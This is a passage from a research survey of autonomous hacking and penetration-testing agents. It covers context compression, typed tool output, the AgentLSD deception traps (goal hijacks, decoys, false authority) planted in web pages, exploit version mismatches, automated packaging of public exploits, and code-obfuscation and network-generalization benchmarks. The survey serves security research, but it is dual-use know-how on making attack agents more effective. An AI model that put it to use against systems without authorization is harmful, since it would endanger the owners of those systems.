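*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that when a summary replaced the history, recent tool failures and unexpected outcomes had less effect on what agents did next. The agents were also worse at recognizing that they had finished. Dropping the oldest turns instead remained competitive at moderate budgets. The experiments do not show whether the summaries left out the relevant facts or the agents failed to use them.

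Two other methods, neither designed specifically for hacking, try to compress more selectively. *ACON* (2025) shortens an output only if it exceeds a set length. It improves its compression instructions by comparing runs that failed with compression to runs that succeeded without it. *TRACER* (2026) learns how much of each tool's output to keep, since an agent that loses a result it needs must run the tool again. For a hacking agent, that could mean another 12-minute scan or another failed login on an account close to lockout.

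A scaffold can reduce these losses by saving the full output to a file and giving the model the summary and the file's location. Reading the original then takes an extra turn, and the model may not open the file because a fluent summary gives little sign that anything is missing.

### Typed output

A typed interface turns a tool's output into fixed fields. For port 80 in the example, the fields might be `port: 80`, `state: filtered` and `usual_service: http`. The name `usual_service` makes it clear that nobody has checked which service is running. PentestGPT v2, an agent built by Deng and colleagues, has typed interfaces for 38 security tools. Each interface defines the permitted inputs, the output fields, the conditions that must hold before the tool runs and the expected effects. It can therefore reject a malformed command before running it, and the model doesn't have to interpret columns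 of text. Adding the tool layer, which also includes documentation and attack sequences, raised success on the XBOW tasks by 14 points.

PentestGPT v2 also uses the parsed output to score evidence. Identifying a service counts 0.3, matching its version to a known vulnerability 0.5, confirming an injection flaw 0.8 and logging in successfully 1.0. The agent averages the scores along a path of discoveries. In Deng and colleagues' example, the path leads from a web server to a login form with a confirmed injection flaw:

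$$E = \frac{0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8}{4} = 0.475$$

The score of 0.8 depends on the parser finding the word "injectable" in the output of `sqlmap`, a tool that tests for database injection. If a new release prints "vulnerable" instead, the parser could miss the finding. With a last score of only 0.3, $E$ would fall to 0.35. The agent would then rate the path as harder and be more likely to keep scanning than to exploit the flaw it has already found.

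A careless parser can also make the opposite mistake. When `sqlmap` finds nothing, it usually prints that the parameters "do not appear to be injectable", and a parser that searched only for "injectable" would record a confirmed flaw. Deng and colleagues don't report either error in their own system, but anyone who maintains 38 parsers has to guard against both whenever a tool changes.

Some tools offer a machine-readable format, such as `nmap`'s XML output, which tends to be more stable than text meant for a screen. It also helps if a parser returns the raw text with a warning when it doesn't recognize its input, because an empty list would look like a scan that found no open ports. Even a correct parser discards whatever its designer did not plan for, such as a note from an administrator in a login message.

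A rigid interface can also make an agent perform worse after an upgrade to a more capable model. VulnBot, another penetration-testing agent, solved 9 of 33 CTF tasks with DeepSeek-V3 but only 3 with GPT-5. Mai and colleagues found from its logs that GPT-5 wrote longer commands, often joining several programs with pipes, and that VulnBot could not handle them.

### Deliberate deception in AgentLSD

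These problems are all accidents, but a target's owner can also plant false information. Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects hacking agents in *AgentLSD*. They wrote 11 web CTF tasks and kept them unpublished until after the tests, so no model could have memorized the solutions. In each trapped run, software between the task and the agent adds one deception to the web pages after the application produces them. The vulnerability, exploit, flag and flag checker stay the same, so the comparison fits the definition of brittleness.

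There are 14 traps in five families.

| Family | Number of traps | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | 4 | Directs the agent to a false objective, such as a fake administrator page |
| Exploration bait | 3 | Advertises a tempting file or address that leads nowhere |
| False validation | 3 | Makes a wrong result look confirmed, for example with a fake flag format |
| Time sink | 3 | Suggests extra work of little value |
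| False authority | 1 | Presents a misleading hint as official |

Six models attempted the original tasks in the same scaffold, with five attempts per task and limits of 30 minutes and 200 turns. They captured 136 flags in 330 runs, or 41 percent. GPT-5 captured the most, with 32 flags in 55 runs, followed by Gemma-4 31B with 28, DeepSeek-V4 Flash with 24 and GPT-OSS 120B with 23. Qwen3-Coder-Next and Mistral Small 4 captured too few flags to be useful in the second phase.

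Gemma, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS then faced all 14 traps without knowing that there might be any. Golinelli and colleagues report the results for the five tasks the models had solved most often. They count an agent as taking the bait in a run if it sends at least one request to a decoy.

| | Gemma-4 31B | DeepSeek-V4 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags without traps, same five tasks | 22 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
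| Trapped runs that took the bait | 39% | 57% | 47% |
| Success after taking the bait | 70% | 87% | 28% |
| Success without taking the bait | 92% | 85% | 65% |
| Median steps spent on decoys | about 4 | about 4 | about 14 |

Combining the two success rates for each model gives roughly 83 percent for Gemma, 86 for DeepSeek and 48 for GPT-OSS, compared with 88, 96 and 76 percent without traps. GPT-OSS lost by far the most, at 28 points. DeepSeek pursued decoys most often but usually left them after a few steps, while GPT-OSS tended to stay. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that leaving a decoy matters more than avoiding it.

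The bait figures only partly support this. Agents that are already struggling explore more pages and so have more chances to reach a decoy. Agents that took the bait would therefore succeed less often even if the decoys did no harm. The count also misses some deceptions, because a fake flag format can mislead an agent that never requests a decoy page. On one task, a fake format reduced DeepSeek's successes from 4 of 5 to 2 of 5.

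Successful runs also typically took 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. On one task that Gemma normally solved in about 10 turns, a false error page added 39 turns, although Gemma still found the flag every time. With a tighter limit on turns or tokens, some of these slower runs would have failed.

Because of the cost, GPT-5 was tested on only the five most damaging traps, in 121 runs. It also lost some flags, so the problem is not confined to the weaker models. But GPT-5 was already about a year old, so these results may not hold for newer models.

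Golinelli and colleagues do not separately report how often agents stopped early. Their agents could submit a flag, learn that it was wrong and continue, which probably prevented some early stops. A real target has no such check, so an agent that accepts a false result there may report it and finish.

### Whether coping with accidents helps against deception

The remedies for accidental problems do little against deception. A honeypot, a fake service that defenders set up to attract attackers, can produce clean output that fits every field of a typed interface. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence scores offer limited protection against this. Removing hidden comments from web pages would block some of the traps in AgentLSD, but it would also remove real clues, which CTF designers often put in those comments.

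The two abilities may go together, because both benefit from checking a surprising result by another method and abandoning a path that produces nothing. Golinelli and colleagues suggest building these habits into the scaffold by requiring independent evidence before the agent changes its goal and limiting how long it pursues an unsupported idea. They have not tested these defences, and a strict limit could also cut off a slow but correct attack.

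A scaffold can fix accidental problems with tool output without improving the model's judgement. An agent that always receives clean, typed output may do well without having to doubt it. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS scored almost the same on the 11 original tasks, with 24 and 23 flags, but reacted very differently to traps. Success under ordinary conditions is therefore probably a weak guide to how well an agent handles deception. This fits poorly with Golinelli and colleagues' remark that robustness tracks ability on the original tasks.

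No experiment appears to have measured how well the same agents handle both garbled pages and traps. AgentLSD could be extended to do so by garbling some pages and adding harmless text to others. Golinelli and colleagues acknowledge that longer pages alone may cause some of the extra effort, though they expect this effect to be small, and the harmless text would help measure it. If the models that handled garbled pages best also handled traps best, one ability would predict the other. The test would need more than three models, because two rankings of three models match by chance one time in six.

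## Version mismatches and non-standard configurations

An agent that reads a scan correctly can still fail with a known exploit because the exploit was written for a slightly different target. Most public exploits use a vulnerability listed in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a catalogue that numbers each known vulnerability and lists the software versions it affects. Researchers often publish exploit code for these vulnerabilities on the code-sharing site GitHub, so an agent may only have to find the right code and run it. This works if four conditions hold.

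| Condition | How it can break | What the agent may see |
|---|---|---|
| Identification: the agent has the right program and version | The scan shows the web server but not the vulnerable application behind it | "Not found", or no shell |
| Version fit: the exploit works on this version | The vendor has already fixed the flaw | "Not found", or no shell |
| Dependencies: the exploit's own code runs on the attacking machine | A library is missing or too new | A Python error, or no shell |
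| Defaults: the exploit's preset paths, ports and other parameters suit the target | The application has another address or requires a login | "Not found", a refused connection, or no shell |

### How each condition breaks

Scanners often read a service's version number from its banner, the text it sends when a client connects. An administrator can change or hide the banner, and even an accurate one may mislead. Linux distributions such as Debian often fix a flaw in the old version of a program instead of upgrading to a new one, so the main version number stays the same. The agent then finds that the CVE lists this version as vulnerable, and finds an exploit that seems to fit, although the flaw has already been patched.

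A port scan also misses software without its own port. Agents were already failing for this reason in 2024, when they recognized a web server but not the components behind it, such as PHPMailer, PHPUnit and Ghostscript. Tools that identify web components from their files and page text can help, but the agent has to suspect there is more to find.

An exploit can fail even when the version number matches. A CVE entry may cover dozens of versions, but the exploit's author may have tested only one. Exploits that corrupt a program's memory are especially fragile because modern operating systems place code and data at random addresses each time a program starts, so the exploit usually has to make the program reveal an address first.

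In a 2026 poster, *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama tested two coding agents on 28 CTF tasks of this kind. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 found the vulnerability in 27 tasks, obtained an address in 15 and solved 11. Codex CLI with GPT-5.3 found it in 26, obtained an address in 18 and solved 16. These results are evidence about memory layout, since the poster does not analyse library versions separately. Layout and version problems can occur together, because the distance between a revealed address and other code in a library may change from one build to the next.

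Dependency failures are usually easier to understand, because they happen on the attacking machine. For example, a script written for Python 2 stops with a syntax error under Python 3. But some exploits catch every error and print that the target is not vulnerable, so an agent that is missing a library may conclude that the vendor has fixed the flaw.

Default ports and paths don't work when an administrator has installed an application in an unusual place, which is why some experiments randomize them. An exploit that requests a page at its usual address then gets "not found", the same reply it would get if a newer version had removed the page or the agent had identified the wrong application.

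Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits and related tools, prints a similarly uninformative message: "Exploit completed, but no session was created." The cause may be a flaw that has been patched, a wrong path, a payload (the code an exploit delivers) built for the wrong processor type, or a firewall that stops the target from connecting back.

An invented example shows how little such a failure reveals. Suppose identification is right with probability 0.9, the version fits with probability 0.8, the dependencies run with probability 0.7 and the defaults match with probability 0.6, all independently. The exploit then works with probability

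$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \approx 0.30$$

The first condition to fail is identification in 14 percent of failures, version fit in 26 percent, dependencies in 31 percent and defaults in 29 percent, so no cause stands out. If a quick test shows that the exploit's own code runs properly, the figures change to about 18 percent for identification, 32 for version fit and 51 for defaults, so the agent should check the application's address and settings before it looks for another exploit.

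### Exploits that do not exist

A model may also invent an exploit. *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) found that models often wrote plausible names for modules that were not in Metasploit. In one case, a model needed a module that lists user accounts, but it wrote an exploit path instead of a scanner path and got the name slightly wrong.

APT-Agent checks each name against a database of 3,253 real modules before it runs anything. It takes the last part of the path, which usually shows what the model intended, and finds the most similar real name. The similarity of two names $x$ and $y$ is

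$$\mathrm{sim}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{d(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

where $d(x,y)$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one name into the other. APT-Agent also fills in required settings that the model left out, such as port numbers, and checks that the payload suits the module's target.

This corrects spelling but doesn't establish that the module fits the target's version. For example, the invented names `shop_upload_v2` and `shop_upload_v3` differ in one of 14 characters, so their similarity is about 0.93, but the modules might work on different releases.

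APT-Agent succeeded in 84.29 percent of attempts on seven services of Metasploitable 2, compared with 18.57 percent for the original PentestGPT. Metasploitable 2 is an old and well-documented practice machine, and the models' training data probably includes many descriptions of how to attack it, so this result is weak evidence of how agents perform on unfamiliar versions.

### Packaging public exploit code

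Mai and colleagues tried to solve the dependency problem in advance by automatically packaging public exploits for TermiAgent. They started with 228,139 CVE entries from 2015 to 2025 and identified 31,332 that might let an attacker run code remotely. They then searched GitHub for exploits and excluded those that required a graphical interface or targeted Windows services, which left 2,185 repositories for 694 vulnerabilities.

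TermiAgent uses a language model to read each repository and fill in a descriptor with 12 fields. Eight describe the environment that the exploit needs:

- the programming language
- its version
- a base image for the container
- system packages
- code libraries
- the main script
- files that the script reads
- container settings

The other four fields give the preparation steps, the attack steps, the command's parameters and an example of its use. The model infers missing details from the code and comments. TermiAgent then builds a container from the environment fields and writes a short manual from the rest.

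This process produced 1,378 packaged exploits, or 63 percent of the 2,185 repositories.

| Type of exploit | Repositories | Packaging success | Average time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script-based | 1,825 | 63.51% | 84 seconds | Container and manual |
| Packet-based | 123 | 94.31% | 41 seconds | Manual |
| Command-line | 113 | 91.15% | 33 seconds | Manual |

The rates for packet-based and command-line exploits are high because the task was easier. TermiAgent only had to write a manual for them. The rates correspond to about 1,159 script-based successes and 219 of the other two types, for a total of 1,378. The repository counts add up to only 2,061, and Mai and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other 124.

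An exploit can be packaged successfully and still fail against a matching target. In a test by Mai and colleagues, TermiAgent packaged 89.1 percent of 231 repositories for 30 vulnerabilities, though these repositories were easier than average to package. The researchers then picked one repository at random for each vulnerability and tried it on a matching target. Of the 30 exploits, 19 worked (63.33 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 46 to 81 percent). The targets were known to have the vulnerability, so the test left out most of the work of identifying the service and its version.

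Mai and colleagues also removed one field of the descriptor at a time.

| Field removed | Packaging success | Exploits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 63.33% |
| Language version | 82.7% | 43.33% |
| Base image | 25.1% | 3.33% |
| System packages | 85.3% | 50.00% |
| Code libraries | 84.0% | 0% |
| Command parameters | 84.4% | 23.33% |

Without the list of code libraries, TermiAgent still packaged 84 percent of the repositories, but none of the tested exploits worked. The containers built correctly, but the code inside them failed because a library was missing, so the packaging rate barely reflected the problem. Removing the command parameters also reduced attack success far more than packaging success, which suggests that defaults matter even after the code runs.

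Packaging helps with dependencies. When Mai and colleagues removed the packaged exploits from TermiAgent running Qwen3-30B, it captured 83 of 230 test hosts, down from 118. But none of the 12 fields records which versions of the target an exploit works on. The agent has to find this information elsewhere, and a well-written manual may make an unsuitable exploit look more reliable than it is.

### Rebuilding vulnerable software

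Several researchers have asked agents to rebuild vulnerable software from its CVE entry and then exploit it. This tests more directly how models handle versions and dependencies, because the agent must install a particular release and get it running. It is easier than a real attack in one respect, since the agent usually has the source code and full control of the target.

Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, built CVE-GENIE, a system that reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities (51 percent) at an average cost of $2.77 each. In a smaller test of installation alone, the best model, o4-mini, set up 32 of 60 projects correctly. Ullah and colleagues checked the installed version of each library or program and checked that each server was running on the expected port.

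The models made three recurring mistakes. They installed the latest version of a package instead of the vulnerable one, assumed without checking that a server had started, and sometimes built a simplified imitation of the project when an installation failed.

Installing the latest version is particularly confusing for an agent. One of the vulnerabilities affects versions of the Python library sqlparse before 0.5.0, so CVE-GENIE's plan specifies version 0.4.4. An agent that installs sqlparse without specifying a version gets a release without the flaw. The installation succeeds and the exploit runs but has no effect, so the agent may spend its remaining turns rewriting a correct exploit.

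CVE-GENIE's first script for verifying this exploit had a similar weakness. It searched the output for the name of the expected error, but another program could have printed that name. After a second model criticized the script, CVE-GENIE added a check of the installed version and confirmed that the error came from the right file. A hacking agent can't usually inspect a remote target this closely, but it can check the version of its own libraries.

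Success also depends on how much software has to work together. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, tested three agents, each with three models, on 80 vulnerabilities. The agents set up a working environment in 20.0 to 38.8 percent of cases. The best combination, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, completed the whole process for 22.5 percent of the vulnerabilities within three attempts.

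Liu and colleagues also tested exploit writing separately, giving each agent a working target and the exact location of the flaw. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code that ran without errors for 56 of the 80 vulnerabilities (70.0 percent), but the code triggered the flaw for only 17 (21.3 percent). In the other 39 cases, the program ran normally but the attack failed, so the agent had no program error to help it find the cause.

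The same agent reproduced 63 percent of the prototype pollution flaws in JavaScript libraries, which mostly required installing packages. It reproduced 8 percent of the flaws that allow remote code execution and none of the database injection flaws. Many of the harder cases needed a database, several connected services or a login.

Liu and colleagues attribute many of the failures to these configurations and logins. Part of the problem is that they did not let the agents use a browser. When they left out some of the login information, performance fell by more than 33.3 percent. An otherwise correct exploit may therefore fail because it never gets past the login page.

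Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their absolute success rates probably underestimate how often current agents succeed. The kinds of mistakes the models made may still be informative, particularly those that leave no error message.

### Failed code in MazeRunner's attacks

*MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often failed code stops a complete attack. Its agent, also called MazeRunner, uses separate model calls to plan tasks, carry them out and review failures. The study compared it with Claude Code and PentestGPT v2 on ten Hack The Box machines released between February and April 2026. Each agent ran once per machine with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and once with DeepSeek-V3.2, using up to 20 million tokens per run.

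With Sonnet, MazeRunner gained at least ordinary user access on six machines and root access on two of these. The other agents each gained user access on two machines and root on none. Across both models, 56 of the 60 runs ended without root. Li and colleagues read the records of these runs and assigned one or more causes to each, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

| Cause | MazeRunner, 17 runs | Claude Code, 20 runs | PentestGPT v2, 19 runs |
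|---|---|---|---|
| Code or payload failure | 52.9% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
| Planning error | 29.4% | 55.0% | 68.4% |
| Forgotten clue | 5.9% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| Giving up too early | 23.5% | 30.0% | 10.5% |
| Failed search for information | 5.9% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Code or payload failure, which includes syntax errors, wrong settings and incompatible environments, contributed to 21 of the 56 runs (37.5 percent). This figure only roughly indicates the harm from version mismatches, because the category also includes ordinary programming mistakes. Misidentifying a service would probably count as a planning error instead.

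Li and colleagues suggest that MazeRunner's share is high because better planning lets more of its runs reach the stage where an exploit has to work, though they note that the comparison does not establish this. The high share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that MazeRunner writes worse code. The counts are also small, at nine runs for MazeRunner, five for Claude Code and seven for PentestGPT v2.

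The model may also matter. Code failures contributed to half of the unsuccessful runs with DeepSeek and a quarter of those with Sonnet. Li and colleagues add that a newer model, Kimi K3, broke into targets by routes that were not in the reference solutions. A stronger model may therefore get around a broken exploit by finding another route, without diagnosing why the exploit failed.

### Diagnosis or the next exploit

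An agent can have good reason to try another exploit when one fails. Mai and colleagues found about three repositories per vulnerability, and one may run where another lacks a library. Switching often takes less work than repairing somebody else's code, but it wastes effort when the cause of the failure lies in the target or in an assumption that all the exploits share.

Suppose an agent starts with an even chance that the target is vulnerable, and each exploit would work 60 percent of the time if it is. After three independent failures, the chance that the target is vulnerable is

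$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4^3}{0.5 \times 0.4^3 + 0.5} \approx 0.06$$

Moving on would then be sensible. But if all three exploits assume the same default path, they are likely to fail together, so the second and third failures add almost no information, and the chance stays close to the 29 percent it was after the first. An agent that counts failures without checking what they have in common will give up too soon.

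Some scaffolds make this kind of diagnosis difficult. To save tokens, the long-term memory in Li and colleagues' APT-Agent records the step number, the command and whether it succeeded, but not the command's output. The agent can use this record to avoid repeating a command, but can't use it to compare two error messages from different turns and notice that both mention the same missing page.

A reviewer in MazeRunner receives the full record of a failed task and decides whether the agent chose the wrong path, made a local mistake such as a bad parameter, or lacked something the task required. In one example, MazeRunner kept the exploit and corrected the choice of encryption algorithm. In another run, which Li and colleagues excluded from the main results, it abandoned a faulty script and used Metasploit for the same attack.

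MazeRunner completed 73.5 percent of the subtasks on five machines with the reviewer and 51.5 percent without it. Removing the reviewer also increased token use by over 80 percent. Li and colleagues chose these machines because the full system had already gained access to them, so the comparison favours the full system. The experiment also doesn't show how often the reviewer named the correct cause. The reviewer might help simply by stopping the agent from repeating a failed command.

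Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* that agents get stuck because they mix deciding which attack to try with deciding how to repair its code. Their agent, Cve2PoC, handles these decisions in separate loops. It reproduced 82.9 percent of the vulnerabilities in one benchmark and 54.3 percent in another, more than the best competing system on both. The comparison is between whole systems, so the separate loops may not account for all of the improvement.

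Feedback works better on small faults than on fundamental ones. In CVE-GENIE, the model usually fixed a minor problem, such as an incomplete check, after one round of criticism. When it had built an imitation of the project, that problem remained even after five rounds. Ullah and colleagues therefore limited the system to one round, which saves money.

The failures Fujiwara and colleagues describe also suggest that agents have trouble with hidden causes. In one task, Claude Code triggered the vulnerability correctly but damaged the program's record of free memory in the process, which made its later steps fail. The agent didn't recognize the damage as the cause and kept trying the same approach.

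When Fujiwara and colleagues gave agents the logs of their own failed attempts at eight of the hardest tasks, the success rate per attempt rose from 2 to 26 percent. The logs evidently contained some of the information needed for a correction. Doubling the time limit to two hours raised the number of solved tasks from 11 to 16 for Claude Code and from 16 to 23 for Codex CLI, so an agent that seems unable to correct a mismatch may have run out of time.

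## Experiments that change the surroundings and keep the vulnerability

Golinelli and colleagues kept the vulnerability fixed and varied its surroundings by adding traps to web pages. *ATOBench* (2026) applies the same idea to penetration-testing agents. It keeps the task, tools and budget fixed and alters selected responses from the target after a command has run.

Both of these study deception, but targets also differ in ways that aren't meant to deceive. Honarvar and colleagues rewrote the source code of CTF tasks. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave the machines on a simulated network new addresses. Zhuo and colleagues randomized the settings of the containers in which their tasks run.

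### Twenty-four versions of one program

Evolve-CTF, the tool that Honarvar and colleagues wrote, takes a task written in Python and changes its code without changing what the program does.

| Change | What Evolve-CTF does |
|---|---|
| Renaming | Replaces the names of variables, functions and classes with programming terms or random strings in several languages |
| Inserted loops | Adds loops that never run, with conditions that are hard to work out by reading |
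| Inserted conditionals | Adds branches that never run, or wraps existing code in error handlers |
| Inserted functions | Adds redundant functions, some with names close to real ones |
| Inserted comments | Adds ordinary programming remarks or meaningless text |
| Combined insertions | Adds all four kinds, with fewer of each |
| Obfuscation | Runs PyObfuscator, a third-party tool that renames everything, encrypts text strings and compresses the code |

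Each task has 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions, including the original. There are six options for insertions (none, one of the four kinds, or the combination), and each can come with or without renaming and with or without obfuscation.

Honarvar and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Four of the models also ran with a high reasoning setting, making 13 configurations. Each configuration had a shell and Python, and attempted every version of 16 tasks five times, for a total of 16 × 13 × 5 = 1,040 attempts per version. The table shows the original and ten of the other versions, with the drop and retained share calculated from the success rates.

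| Version | Success | 90% range | Drop | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 96.7–99.3 | – | – |
| Renaming | 97.3% | 95.8–98.9 | 0.7 points | 99% |
| Inserted comments | 97.0% | 95.1–98.9 | 1.0 | 99% |
| Inserted conditionals | 95.1% | 93.0–97.2 | 2.9 | 97% |
| Inserted functions | 94.3% | 91.9–96.8 | 3.7 | 96% |
| Inserted loops | 88.5% | 85.4–91.5 | 9.5 | 90% |
| Inserted loops and renaming | 81.2% | 76.9–85.4 | 16.8 | 83% |
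| Combined insertions | 64.0% | 58.9–69.2 | 34.0 | 65% |
| Combined insertions and renaming | 55.7% | 50.3–61.1 | 42.3 | 57% |
| Obfuscation | 28.4% | 22.8–33.9 | 69.6 | 29% |
| Inserted conditionals and obfuscation | 22.9% | 17.5–28.3 | 75.1 | 23% |

Renaming alone made almost no difference to the agents' performance, which counts against the idea that they rely on recognizable names in the source code. No single kind of inserted code hurt them much either, but combining the kinds did. The separate drops for loops, conditionals, functions and comments add up to 17.1 points, while the combination lowered performance by 34.0 points, about twice as much. Length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Evolve-CTF limits the number of insertions so that a combined version is about as long as a version with one kind.

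Renaming may also do more harm when the code is already cluttered. It lowered the score by 0.7 points on the original code and by 8.3 points on top of the combined insertions. The ranges for the 55.7 percent version and the next easiest overlap in Honarvar and colleagues' table, although they describe the gap as statistically significant. If the two results are treated as independent, the 95 percent range for the gap is about −1 to 17 points. The order of the 12 obfuscated versions is even less certain, because their scores all fell between 22.9 and 28.8 percent.

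These averages understate how badly the obfuscator affected tasks that require reading code. Three of the 16 tasks ask the agent only to run a script that reveals the flag, and nearly every attempt on them succeeded even when the code was unreadable. These three tasks account for about two-thirds of the successes on obfuscated code. If every attempt on them succeeded, the success rate on the other 13 tasks was about 97.5 percent on the original code, 56 percent with combined insertions and 12 percent with obfuscation.

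### More work under a fixed token limit

Each run could use up to 200,000 tokens, and 97.9 percent of the failed runs reached this limit. Only 1.1 percent failed by submitting three wrong flags. The agents therefore usually ran out of tokens before reaching any conclusion about the rewritten code, and seldom reached a false one.

Their command records fit this. The agents ran 4,440 commands on the original tasks and 8,776 on the versions with combined insertions. Much of the increase came from `grep`, which they used 1,786 times on the combined versions but which was not among their ten most common commands on the originals. In one successful run, DeepSeek V3.2 did what a human analyst might well do: it searched a cluttered program for functions that convert between text and numbers, which encryption code often uses, and then read only the 11 lines around a match.

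The 34-point drop therefore applies only to this limit. Honarvar and colleagues accept that some failed runs might succeed with a higher limit, but argue that the need for extra effort is itself a finding. Their limit was generous for the original tasks, but testers have allowed 500 times as much on a simulated network.

With the obfuscator, a solver has to notice that the code is compressed and write a script to unpack it before using the original method. It is debatable whether this version still tests brittleness, because human experts would need the extra step too, and the experiment has no human baseline for how much it would slow them down. The versions with inserted code are a cleaner test because they require no new technique.

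In two attempts at the same obfuscated task, DeepSeek V3.2 evidently had the knowledge it needed, but a small mistake led one of them to fail. Both times, the model quickly recognized the compression and wrote an unpacking script. In one attempt the script worked, and the model then solved the task fairly easily. In the other, the script had a syntax error, and the model tried several approaches that didn't work before it wrote a correct script. By then it had used most of its tokens, and the run failed.

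With the same tools, Gemini 3 Pro did better than the other models on combined insertions and on several obfuscated versions. A high reasoning setting had little effect on most models, though it helped GPT-5.1 somewhat and slightly hurt Gemini 3 Pro. Comparisons on a single task are unreliable, because five attempts at a true success rate of 50 percent give a standard error of 22 points. For comparison, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) uses 400 runs to measure the consistency of attacks on one unchanging target.

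### Tasks that models could already solve

Honarvar and colleagues started with 18 Cybench tasks and 20 InterCode tasks that have a solution in Python. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on them and kept only the tasks that these models solved reliably, which left two from Cybench and 19 from InterCode. They then removed five InterCode tasks because the code had deliberate syntax errors or the reference solutions had problems.

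Because of the selection, the results mostly concern high-school tasks with short programs. On harder tasks, where an agent has fewer tokens to spare, the same insertions could cause a larger drop. The selection doesn't inflate the baseline with lucky runs, because the experiment measured the baseline again with newer models.

Models seem to have rarely submitted memorized flags. Rewriting the code doesn't change the program's behaviour or its flag, so a model that remembered the flag could submit it even if it couldn't read the code. But the success rate on obfuscated code was low. It is harder to rule out that models remembered a method, because they could still use it once they had found the relevant lines.

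This experiment changed only the source code. The agents didn't have to deal with a different port, an unfamiliar error message or a harmless service beside the vulnerable one, so their success with renamed variables is weak evidence about how they would handle a renamed directory on a server.

### One network with six sets of addresses

Ondřej and colleagues trained agents on five copies of a simulated company network and tested them on a sixth. The copies differ only in the IP addresses of machines and subnets (blocks of addresses). Machines use these addresses to find one another, and an administrator can reassign them.

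The network has two subnets with five machines each, and a firewall limits the traffic between them. The agent starts on a randomly chosen machine in the client subnet. It has to find and take over the server that holds the valuable data, then copy the data to a machine on the internet, all within 100 steps. The simulator, NetSecGame, offers five actions:

- scan a network for machines
- find the services on a machine
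- find the data on a machine
- exploit a service
- copy data from one machine to another

Each action also needs a source, a target and sometimes a service or data item. With $N = 11$ machines (including the one on the internet), $M = 4$ networks, $S = 13$ services and $D = 5$ data items, the number of possible actions is

$$NM + 2N^2 + NS + N^2D = 44 + 242 + 143 + 605 = 1034$$

Most are unavailable at any one time, because an agent can use only what it has already discovered.

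Several of the agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. DDQN is a variant meant to make these estimates more stable. MAML and Reptile are meta-learning methods, which train a network to adapt to a new task after a little practice. Ondřej and colleagues also tested the ReAct agent, a prompted language model (gpt-oss-120b) with no training on NetSecGame.

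| Agent | How it chooses an action | Success on the sixth network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks any available action | 6.0% |
| DQN | Scores actions from 12 numerical features | 2.1% |
| DQN with a second store of successful steps | Same | 3.1% |
| DDQN | Scores actions from a numerical encoding of the text that describes the network | 0% |
| Reptile | Uses the 12 features and practises on the sixth network first | 2.8% |
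| MAML | Same | 40.0% |
| Conceptual | Learns about types of machine instead of addresses | 65.5% |
| LLM-BERT | A language model describes the situation and smaller trained models choose | 51.6% |
| ReAct | A language model reads the situation and chooses | 95.1% |

Measuring brittleness also requires each agent's success rate on a familiar network. The basic DQN won 25.2 percent of its runs when it trained and tested on the same network, so its drop was 23.1 points and it retained about 8 percent of its success. The DQN with two stores won 35.4 percent on a familiar network. It won 2.5 percent on the sixth network, according to the table of its separate experiments, so its drop was 32.9 points. The overall comparison lists a slightly higher figure for the sixth network. Each drop compares agents that are not quite the same, because the DQNs tested on a familiar network had trained on only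 that network.

LLM-BERT won 52.2 percent on one of its training networks and 51.6 percent on the sixth network. The 0.6-point drop is far smaller than the sampling error. Four of the conceptual agent's five training runs ended when it reached 95 percent, which suggests a drop of about 30 points. That estimate is probably somewhat too large, because the first score above a threshold tends to be a lucky one.

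The DDQN has the largest apparent drop, from 100 percent on all five training networks to zero on the sixth. However, Ondřej and colleagues later write that it also never won on a familiar network, and that the basic DQN did worse there than random choice. If those statements are correct, both agents already did poorly on a familiar network, so the experiment provides little evidence about how brittle they are.

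### Addresses, roles and untrained models

The DDQN uses a small language model to turn a text description of the network into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings should get similar embeddings, but when Ondřej and colleagues embedded the same situations with four different address ranges, they found four separate clusters. On the sixth network, the DDQN therefore received inputs unlike any from its training and could not recognize familiar situations with new addresses.

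The conceptual agent avoids this by replacing each address with a description before learning. A machine that accepts remote logins might become `host0-port22/TCP`, whatever its address. The agent chooses an action for this kind of machine, and a translation step then finds the address of a real machine that fits the description, usually picking at random if there are several. This can waste steps. The agent's successful runs took about 50 steps on average, compared with 28 for ReAct. Its training took 331,000 runs.

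The basic DQN does not fit this explanation. Its 12 features include how many services a machine runs and whether the agent already controls it, but no addresses, so changing the addresses should not make the sixth network look different from the other five. Ondřej and colleagues acknowledge that performance fell even without address information, but they don't identify the cause. MAML won 40 percent of its runs with the same features after practising on the test network, so the features were of some use. The DQN might have failed because training on five networks was unstable, or because some other difference between the networks affected its choices.

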